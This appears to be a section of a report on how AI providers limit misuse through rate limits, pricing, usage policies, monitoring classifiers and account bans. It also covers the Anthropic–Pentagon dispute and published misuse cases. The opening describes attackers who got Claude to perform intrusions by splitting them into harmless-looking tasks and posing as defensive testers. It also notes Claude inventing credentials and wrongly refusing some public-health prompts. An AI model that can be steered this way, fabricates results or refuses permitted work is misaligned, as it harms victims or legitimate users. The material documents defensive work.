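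Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group's system, built around Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, split each intrusion into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were running defensive tests. They attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

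Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, it spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a weakness, writing an exploit and breaking in, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Stealing and sorting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. Each minute of the operator's time therefore directed roughly 20 to 30 minutes of Claude's work, and the system worked on several targets at once.

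At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in its public summary and corrected the error a day later. Five requests a second is 300 a minute, and in late 2026 Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 4,000 a minute for Opus 5.5. An attack at that speed would fit well within a small business customer's limits.

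Anthropic could set the limit low enough to hold agents to a human pace, but then honest programmers could not use agents either. Several requests a second are good evidence that software is sending them, but a legitimate coding agent can work that fast too. Limits may not have been the main constraint on this group, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so the operators had to check its results.

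A slower attack gives the victim and the provider more time to respond. Anthropic needed ten days to map the full 2025 campaign, and banned accounts as it found them. Some attacks in its September 2026 report left much less time. One intruder went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. By the time of that report, Anthropic had seen the methods of the 2025 campaign in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

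### Making bulk misuse unprofitable

A provider can also try to make each request cost more than it earns the attacker. An attack by bulk message pays when

pG > c

where p is the probability that a recipient responds, G is the attacker's gain from each response, and c is the cost per message. The attacker can choose targets to raise p or G, while the provider influences c.

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992, printed 1993) describes the classic scheme for raising c, designed for junk email. For each message, the sender's computer must solve a puzzle that is moderately hard to solve and very easy to check, for instance one that takes ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. Solving a thousand puzzles must also take a thousand times as much computation as solving one. One example in the paper is finding the square root of a number modulo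 a large prime. With a 1,024-bit prime, this takes about a thousand multiplications, and checking the answer takes one.

The puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so a spammer cannot reuse a solution. To avoid punishing honest bulk mail, such as a conference announcement, Dwork and Naor would let its senders pay a fee to an authority that holds a secret shortcut for solving the puzzles. Recipients could also exempt friends and mailing lists.

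In 2004 Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to deter spammers. They put the cost of running a spammer's computer at about $1 a day and assumed that the spammer would want to clear another $1 per machine. Spammers had once charged advertisers as much as 0.1 cents a message, so a machine would earn the $2 by sending 2,000 messages a day. Each puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to hold a machine to that number. An average computer sent about 60 ordinary emails a day, so its owner could still send 33 times the average. But spammers would buy fast machines, perhaps four times as fast as other people's, so the puzzles would have to be harder and the owner of an ordinary machine could send only about eight times the average.

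Spammers also hijack other people's computers, and then pay nothing for the electricity or hardware. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million hijacked machines and asked what would cut spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate email. Each machine could send only 250 messages a day, so each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds. That limit is about four times what an average user sends, and many honest people send more. Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable, according to CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure.

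The same arithmetic works for AI-written messages, with the $0.0009 from the phishing example as c. This leaves out the costs of finding addresses, sending the messages and collecting the money, so the real cost is higher. Laurie and Clayton estimated from press reports that about 0.003% of recipients bought something in response to spam. At that rate an attacker needs to gain more than $30 per response, which is possible for a thief who empties bank accounts but not for a seller of cheap goods. Laurie and Clayton also cited response rates of 0.7% to 1.6% for promotions that customers had agreed to receive, and at 0.7% a gain of 13 cents is enough. A good phishing message is tailored to its recipient, so its response rate probably falls between those for spam and for agreed promotions. The spam rate comes from product advertising in 2002 and 2003, so it is a rough guide to modern fraud.

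To deter such attacks by price alone, a provider would have to charge far more. If one recipient in a thousand responds and each response is worth $100, the price per message must exceed 10 cents, about 110 times the present price. At 10 cents, a company that sends a million honest replies to its customers would pay $100,000 instead of $900. This is the problem Laurie and Clayton described, and it is arguably worse here because honest businesses use AI in bulk far more than ordinary people sent email in 2004. An AI provider also charges only for writing the text, so a fraudster can send one message to a thousand people without paying the provider again, which Dwork and Naor's puzzles would have prevented.

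To spare honest users, Debin Liu and L. Jean Camp proposed in 2006 making the puzzles hard only for senders with a poor record or none. Liu set out the scheme a year later in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*. A new sender must do a lot of computation for each message. The amount drops to a low level after several legitimate messages, and one detected spam message returns it to the high level for a set time. This would hurt few honest people, because about 95% of email from previously unseen addresses was malicious. Liu thought the scheme would still work if hijacked machines cut spammers' costs by a factor of ten or twenty.

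The usage tiers of AI providers resemble Liu's scheme, but newcomers face low limits instead of high costs. Liu's scheme rewarded senders for good behaviour, while AI providers mainly reward customers for spending money, although Anthropic also considers account standing. A criminal can buy a good record at OpenAI for $500, and a thief with an honest customer's API key gets that customer's record for free.

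Liu's scheme also assumes that someone will spot a hijacked machine within minutes. In one of the intrusions linked to ShinyHunters, however, the attacker used a stolen AI key for about three weeks. For that attacker, c was close to zero, and the victim presumably paid the bill. Organisations that use Anthropic or OpenAI can limit such losses in advance by setting their own spending limits below the provider's cap.

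### Competition over limits

Providers have commercial reasons to raise their limits. In January 2025 DeepSeek set no rate limit and promised to try to serve every request. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, had seen no other hosted model without a rate limit, and expected high limits to become a "key competitive differentiator" as companies used models to process large amounts of data. DeepSeek has since capped simultaneous requests, but customers can ask it to raise the cap to match their business needs, at no extra charge.

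In *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, Google announced lower spending requirements for its higher tiers and faster automatic upgrades for customers with a good payment history. It also appears to have quadrupled the limit on Tier 2 use, from $50 per ten minutes in what seems to be an earlier version of its rules to $200 by July 2026. On its separate platform for businesses, Google Cloud sets no request limit for individual tiers, only a general ceiling of 30,000 requests a minute for each model in each region. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 4,000 requests a minute for Opus 5.5, compared with 1,000 for the earlier Opus 5.

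More computing capacity would also allow higher limits, so competition may not explain all of these changes. But a provider that cut its limits to prevent misuse would lose some of its largest customers, and an attacker could move the same work to a rival or to an open-weight model, where no provider sets a limit.

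## What the terms prohibit and whom they bind

Rate limits apply regardless of what a customer uses the service for. Providers set their rules about purpose in the usage policy. The policy alone stops few determined people, because a criminal can accept it and ignore it, but honest customers can learn from it which uses are prohibited.

### How the policies are built

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the longest of the three large American providers' policies. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, and it opens with 15 groups of bans that apply to everyone. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are much shorter, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) fits on about a page.

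Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all ban child sexual abuse material, help for violent extremists, fraud, and intimate images of people who have not consented. Their other bans differ. Anthropic forbids erotic chats and Google forbids pornography, while OpenAI has no general ban on sexual content for adults. OpenAI forbids real-money gambling. Anthropic also forbids sustained and needless cruelty towards its models.

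The terms allow some uses only with precautions. Anthropic names eleven areas, including medicine, credit, hiring and immigration, in which a qualified person must review the model's recommendation before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved. General information is exempt, so a clinic's chatbot may explain how a disease works without review, but a clinician must first review any answer that interprets a patient's test results. Where the law allows, some decisions wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, also need no review. OpenAI requires human review of high-stakes decisions in a similar list of areas, and Google requires human supervision of automated decisions that damage someone's rights.

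Approved customers can get some of the bans relaxed, for example through the verification programmes for security and biology. OpenAI also grants exceptions case by case, after reviewing the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Any use for national security, law enforcement or intelligence needs OpenAI's approval. Anthropic may write different restrictions into a government customer's contract if it judges the safeguards adequate. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. Its policy describes no way to apply for an exception, so a documentary maker cannot easily find out in advance whether a film qualifies.

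The policies also protect the provider's business, most obviously by restricting the training of other models. Anthropic forbids customers to train any AI model on Claude's answers without permission. Read literally, this covers a university group training a small program to sort its email. OpenAI forbids only training for models intended as substitutes for its own, so it would probably allow the email sorter. But it forbids many more ways of helping to train a substitute, including writing training tasks, scoring answers and filtering data, even if someone else trains the model. OpenAI's stated reason is safety, since a model trained on its answers can pick up the abilities without the safeguards. That concern is real, but the rule also keeps out competitors, and a company that cared only about safety would have less reason to exempt small models that do not compete with it.

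Developers that release model weights write similar policies. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers a family of medical models and any model derived from them. Anyone who holds the models must also not let others use them for prohibited purposes.

### Exact and vague prohibitions

The three hosted policies differ most in how precisely they describe what they forbid:

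| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Destroying, compromising or breaching another's system, including "malicious or abusive cyber activity" | Eight listed acts, including looking for weaknesses without the owner's permission; authorised research exempt | Content that facilitates malware, phishing, or harm to others' services |
| Surveillance | Unauthorised monitoring and profiling; face databases without consent; live biometric identification in public | Tracking people without consent through location, biometrics, communications or associations; predictive policing | Tracking or monitoring people without their consent |
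| Political persuasion | Campaigning and lobbying, as well as election interference | Deception, such as fake candidates, false voting information and automated messages that hide their artificial origin | Misleading claims about democratic processes, made in order to deceive |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google differ on whether an engineer may use a model to look for weaknesses in a shop's website without asking, if she intends to tell the owner about any she finds. Anthropic forbids this unless the shop has invited such reports. OpenAI's wording is unclear on this, because looking for a weakness is arguably not yet a breach. Google's wording probably does not cover it unless the search disrupts the site.

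The providers disagree more sharply about political persuasion. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* ban scaled campaign messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, whether or not the messages are true. A candidate therefore cannot use OpenAI's models to write 10,000 honest letters, each tailored to a voter. Anthropic would allow the letters if they were truthful and did not hide that a machine wrote them. Google's policy has no rule against honest campaigning. OpenAI's rule therefore mostly affects which company's model writes the letters, because a campaign that OpenAI turns away can use a competitor.

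Kevin Klyman, then at Stanford University, collected the policies of 30 developers for *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) and found them fragmented, with 127 distinct restrictions among them. Developers used the policies to exclude competitors and whole industries as well as to prevent harm, and they rarely disclosed how they enforced them.

OpenAI's policies began in 2021 with rules for particular products, such as a ban on generators of tweets and Instagram posts. By January 2024 it had universal rules alongside separate lists for developers and for custom chatbots, as Bai (2024) described in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*. In October 2025 it adopted a single set of rules for all its products. The 2026 version added the longer rules on training and the approval requirements for national security work.

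In August 2025, Anthropic announced in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that it was replacing its blanket ban on political content with narrower bans on deceptive or disruptive uses. Users had complained that the old rule limited legitimate research and writing, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. Anthropic now also states that its policy does not categorically exclude any industry, though its ban on weapons work would leave a weapons maker few permitted uses. Google rewrote its policy in simpler language in December 2024 without changing the rules themselves, according to its *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

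### The free-speech criticism

Some critics object to rules that prohibit lawful speech. In *"That Violates My Policies"*, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, judged eight providers against international human rights law. That law requires restrictions on speech to be clear, serve a legitimate aim and be no broader than necessary. They found that the providers' rules on hate speech and disinformation were generally vague and not tied to a defined aim.

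Anthropic's current policy still has wording of this kind, forbidding conspiratorial narratives meant to target a particular group, person or entity. A reporter's draft about suspected collusion between a company and its regulator fits that description, yet it is also good journalism if the suspicion is right. Anthropic cannot know whether it is right when the reporter asks for help with the draft.

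In practice, the models have become less restrictive than the wording of the terms suggests. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also put 512 lawful but controversial requests to the eight models, 64 to each. Outright refusals had become rare, and the models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were more open than in a similar test in 2024. The models were still more willing to argue for a position in the abstract than to write a social media post supporting it. In the overall ranking, xAI's Grok 4 came first with about 65% and Alibaba's Qwen model came last with about 22%.

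The providers have responded partly with this change in behaviour and partly with assurances. OpenAI says it aims to give users as much control as possible within safe limits, and it lets them appeal. Anthropic says that a block by its automatic safeguards does not by itself mean that the user broke the policy. One practical argument for broad wording is that nobody can list every abuse in advance, and a provider with a short, exact list could not easily close the account of someone who invents a new one. But the vague rule remains in force, so users can still lose their accounts over requests that the model answered.

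### How a policy becomes binding

A usage policy binds customers because the terms of service incorporate it. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, anyone who uses the Gemini API thereby agrees to Google's terms and prohibited-use policy. Anthropic has separate terms for individual subscribers and businesses, but both incorporate the same usage policy. A court would not necessarily enforce these terms and policies.

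Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, studied the terms of 86 AI tools and found that the overwhelming majority let the provider, but not the user, change them at any time. The large providers do give some warning. OpenAI published its latest changes on 21 October, 30 days before they took effect, and Anthropic promises to email customers. Most people will not notice the changes, though. Newman and Sawicki cite a 2014 study in which only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to the terms.

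Anthropic counts anyone who submits input as a user, including the customers of a business that has built Claude into its own product. Those customers normally accept only the business's own terms and may never have seen Anthropic's policy. They may not know whose model they are using, because Anthropic requires a public chatbot to disclose that it is AI but not to name Claude. In practice, the business has to prohibit the same uses in its own terms and act against customers who break them, or risk losing its account for what they do.

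Providers restrict the resale of model access more tightly than ordinary products built on their models. Since November, anyone who runs a service that gives outsiders direct access to OpenAI's models has needed OpenAI's approval, but developers don't need it for apps that only use a model for their features. Anthropic bans unauthorised resale, including services that route other people's requests through a consumer subscription.

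Copies of the rules that companies pass on to customers can also go out of date. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, includes a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* in its customer documents. The copy dates from November 2025, so a customer who relied on it would miss the rules OpenAI added a year later.

### Laws that require terms

In a few places the law requires providers to write such terms. The California AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies to companies whose generative AI system has more than a million monthly users and is open to the public in California. They must put a hidden marker in the images, video and audio their system makes, so that people can trace where the material came from. A company that licenses its system to others must require by contract that they keep the system's ability to add this marker. If the company learns that a licensee has removed that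 ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. The penalty for the company is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. Under a 2025 amendment, these duties start on 2 August 2026.

This duty probably affects hosted access less than it seems to. A customer who uses a model through an API cannot change it, and the provider adds the marker on its own computers. Someone could strip the marker from a finished picture, but that would not change the system. The duty matters more for a licensee that runs its own copy. The provider is less likely to find out about a change there, and the 96 hours begin only when it does.

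The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give downstream developers documentation that includes any acceptable use policy, but it does not prescribe what such a policy should forbid. The Act also bans some uses itself, such as inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* tells customers in the EU not to use its services for any of the banned uses. OpenAI's general policy has nearly the same rule on inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, and it applies to customers both inside and outside the EU.

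### What the provider cannot see

Suppose a recruitment software firm buys access to an OpenAI model through a cloud platform, and a manager at an employer that subscribes to the software uses it to rank 300 applicants. OpenAI forbids automating such decisions without human review. The manager knows whether anyone read the applications before the rejections went out. The recruitment firm can perhaps tell that somebody opened the ranking. The cloud platform knows the recruitment firm but probably not the employer. OpenAI sees, at most, 300 CVs and an instruction to score them, which look the same whether or not a person checks the result.

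A provider can enforce some rules by reading the conversation, such as a ban on requests for ransomware. Many others depend on facts outside the conversation, such as whether a website's owner agreed to a security test, whether a clinician reviewed an answer, or whether a voter learned that AI wrote a letter. For these, the provider has to rely on what customers tell it, and that information becomes less reliable with each intermediary.

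Providers can have almost no view of how military customers use their models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, the version of Claude that national security customers reach through Anthropic's partners. According to the order, prompts receive risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see them, and the monitoring cannot block anything. Anthropic's restrictions on the US Defense Department were therefore "a purely contractual limit", and they became the subject of the largest dispute so far over an AI provider's terms.

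### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude under a special policy looser than the public one. The department could use the model to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human control. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

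That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but the two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made surveillance possible on a scale that existing law had not anticipated. The department held that the military, not a supplier, decides how to fight within the law. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, so government policy on this point works against use restrictions.

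On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would name it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

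Anthropic challenged the decisions in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, denied it due process and misused one of the statutes. By then the government accepted that Anthropic had no hidden access to models in military systems and that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Lin also pointed out that threatening to treat Anthropic as essential under the Defense Production Act made little sense if the company was a danger.

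In the other case, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the second statute on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing work that the department thought its contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He accepted that the company's intentions might be noble but held that they were irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, the law was not aimed at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

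The two courts were partly looking at different kinds of restriction. Lin stressed that the usage policy was only a contract and that Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means. Katsas stressed that Anthropic also trains its models to refuse certain tasks. Both descriptions are accurate, because Anthropic cannot control a deployed copy but does train the next version. Its general willingness to build in refusals worried the majority. In the one real instance of refusals getting in the way, the commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, in 2025. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and Lin found no sign of malice.

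Thayer (2026), defending the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a supplier of critical technology is free to decline the business but creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Seventeen former national security officials disagreed in a brief to the appeals court. They warned that developers could not promise to build AI safely if any safeguard the department dislikes might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Their argument seems stronger because the department could have protected its operations by buying from another supplier, as Lin also said. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch.

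Since the rulings, the department may bar contractors from using Claude on department work, but the rest of the federal government may still buy it. In September the department expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In November Emil Michael, the department's head of research, complained on television that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*). Those bans are in Anthropic's public policy and were not among the two restrictions it had insisted on keeping for the department. They may still be a problem for a weapons contractor that buys Claude on ordinary commercial terms.

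On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Congress could also settle the matter. In July a defence spending bill included a ban on designating an American company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

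Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost the department as a customer, and with it any influence over what the department does with other models. OpenAI says its contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On paper, these limits go at least as far as those the department refused to accept from Anthropic. How much they restrain the department depends on the exact wording of the contracts and on whether OpenAI can see how the department uses its models.

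## Detecting prohibited use and suspending accounts

Anthropic cannot watch what the military does with Claude, but it can check most other customers' requests. Reading a request is easier than working out its purpose. Brundage and colleagues asked in 2018 how effectively a provider can determine whether a use is malicious, and the answer depends on the type of misuse. Providers can reliably recognise previously catalogued child abuse images. They do much worse with rare crimes that look like ordinary work, and nobody knows how many of those they miss.

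### Warning signs in usage records

Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) set out an early design for monitoring in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*. They pointed out that providers already have some of the data they need because they record requests for billing. In their design, one program collects each request and its answer, the request's time, size and origin, and by-products of the processing, such as a numerical description of a face. A second program compares these records with a list of warning signs.

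Their main example was face recognition. A customer who sends requests at a very high rate, or pictures with a great many faces, may be watching crowds. One who keeps looking for the same face in pictures from different places may be tracking a person. If the pictures also contain placards, the customer may be screening a protest. To catch abuses nobody has foreseen, the provider can look for unusual behaviour, such as a customer who suddenly uses face recognition far more than before, or uses it differently from other customers.

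Javadi and colleagues stressed that such signs usually justify a closer look but rarely prove misuse. For example, a stadium that searches its cameras for lost children would also set off the crowd warning.

They also saw legal reasons why a European provider might prefer not to monitor its customers. Under the EU rules of the time, a company that passively stored its customers' material was not liable for illegal content it did not know about. It was unclear whether this protection covered AI services. If it did, a provider that monitored its customers might lose it, or would at least have to act quickly on any illegal content it found, so it might rather "play dumb". Monitoring images could also require the explicit consent of the people in them, and the provider could not identify those people without first processing the images. A law that required monitoring could remove the need for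 consent. Anthropic and OpenAI now monitor their users anyway and publish some of the misuse they find.

### Classifiers and false alarms

Providers can learn more about a user's aims from a chatbot conversation than from a billing record, because users often write down what they want. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models instructed or specially trained to recognise particular violations, and the company can run several on the same conversation, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). OpenAI combines classifiers with blocklists and with reasoning models, which work through a case step by step, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Both companies also use hash matching, in which a program reduces an uploaded image to a short code and compares it with the codes of known abuse images.

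Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that users hold 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them malicious. A filter catches 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. A second check then keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Malicious conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that is malicious |
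|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the filter | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

The filter is wrong about only one harmless conversation in a thousand, yet more than 99% of its flags are false. In general, if b is the share of conversations that are malicious, s the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then the share P of flags that are correct is

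P = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

When b is very small, increasing s raises P only slightly. Catching all 100 malicious conversations would raise P from 0.94% to 0.99%, while halving the false alarms would almost double it.

The second check makes the work manageable. If a person needs five minutes for each flag, 10,000 flags a day would take more than 100 full-time reviewers, but the 186 that remain after the second check take about two. However, 14 or 15 malicious conversations a day now go unnoticed, most of them because the second check wrongly cleared them.

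These figures also hold only if the second check does not repeat the filter's mistakes. Both might wrongly flag a murder scene in a novel, for example. If the second check kept 10% of the false alarms, 1,000 harmless conversations would still be flagged and only 8% of the flags would be correct.

How certain a provider needs to be of misuse depends on how it plans to respond. Withholding one answer wastes a little of an honest user's time, so a provider can do it on weak evidence. Closing an account does more harm, and sending police to someone's home does more still.

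### Account histories, tips and investigators

A provider can be more certain if it looks at several conversations from the same account. With the filter above, an honest user who has 20 conversations in a month has about a 2% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a one in 900,000 chance of three or more. A user who has five malicious conversations has a more than 99% chance of at least three flags. A provider that waited for the third flag before acting would therefore avoid nearly all random errors.

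Many errors aren't random, though. A crime novelist or a teacher of computer security may trigger the filter every week for the same innocent reason. Waiting for more flags is also dangerous where a single answer could do great harm, as with toxins. OpenAI has said that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several, and that it has trained ChatGPT to recognize such patterns.

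Account history should also help detect stolen keys, since a thief's requests probably differ from those of the company that owns the key. But the ShinyHunters attacker held a stolen key for about three weeks, and in that time broke into a French retail chain, continued an attack on a non-profit organisation and worked on a website that sold stolen payment cards. A sharp change in the account's usual activity could have revealed the theft sooner, although a large company's staff may use a model for so many things that new activity doesn't stand out.

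Trained human reviewers at OpenAI make the harder decisions. They read a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time, then dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case. OpenAI also has investigators who search for fraud without waiting for a flag, and it accepts reports from users and outside organisations.

A tip from outside can help more than a better classifier because it raises b. If half the accounts under investigation are malicious, the filter above is right 99.9% of the time. In 2026 a tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to a network of accounts, probably in Cambodia, that ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated law enforcement, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026). The network used ChatGPT largely for translation and office work, such as internal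 announcements and records of employees' debts, which a fraud filter could easily miss. Some conversations mentioned detention and attempts to escape, so some of the users may have been trafficking victims themselves.

### Refusal, warning and suspension

The mildest response to prohibited use is for the model to refuse the request. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes how ChatGPT declined to help a user connected to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user had also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on other covert operations, and OpenAI learned from those reports of a much larger effort to suppress dissent. A refusal leaves the account open, so the user can try again, but investigators can also learn more.

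The next steps are warnings, suspension and a permanent ban. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. OpenAI and Anthropic let users appeal. Anthropic requires people to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. Its individual subscribers can still export their data if they are banned under the usage policy.

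### What the companies have caught

Anthropic published its latest misuse report on 10 September 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The report covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so readers can learn little from them about typical misuse.

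In one case, a Russian-speaking group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic considers the group consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Other attackers, suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. Anthropic banned the people responsible and passed on what it had learned, but these victims had already lost their data.

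Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. It credits their safeguards, which is plausible. But there was also less opportunity for misuse, because the public had access to Fable for only about two of the nine months and Mythos went only to approved users.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is Anthropic's study of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse. It matches 13,873 observed actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage.

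The score adds its three parts, whereas traditional risk formulas multiply them. Under multiplication, an attacker who had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero. Guru and colleagues wanted such attackers to stand out so that a provider could catch them before there is a victim. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether the attack will succeed.

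The attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their risk score. The number of techniques they used was also a poor guide to risk. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts used. The clearest marker of high risk was moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts studied. Anthropic has since extended its classifiers to cover this behaviour.

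The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year-long study period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They included only accounts whose activity Anthropic knew in enough detail to classify, so a change in which cases its investigators looked at closely could also have raised or lowered the percentage, even if attackers had not changed.

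OpenAI reports more often and concentrates on fraud and propaganda. In February 2026 it announced bans on romance scammers, people posing as law firms, and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement (Reuters, *From dating scams to fake lawyers*, 2026). In June it banned two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that had tried to influence American debates about AI (OpenAI, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, 2026). In August it banned Russian accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" in Israel (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026).

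In October OpenAI described an Iranian operation that invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen outlets. The operators' social media comments attracted little attention, and they exaggerated their success in internal reports, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. OpenAI gave a Russian operation in the same report its highest impact rating so far, five on a scale of six.

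According to CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations*, OpenAI has studied 30 influence operations since early 2024, or about one a month. This could be because few propagandists use ChatGPT or because OpenAI finds only the careless ones. A provider could help tell which by having testers imitate known scams on its service and counting how many its monitors catch, but that would measure detection only for the kinds of misuse the testers think of.

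Some banned groups return with other accounts. OpenAI reported on a Russian operation it called Stop News in October 2024 and banned another set of the operation's accounts a year later. The operators were also using other companies' tools to make videos, according to OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025). In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI noted that such groups seldom keep to one platform and sometimes use several AI models. A ban may therefore delay them by only a few days, and the company that issued it can rarely see where they went next.

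### Bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts, at first under the title *Platform Security* (2025) and then as *System Trust and Reporting*, in editions of August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
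| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

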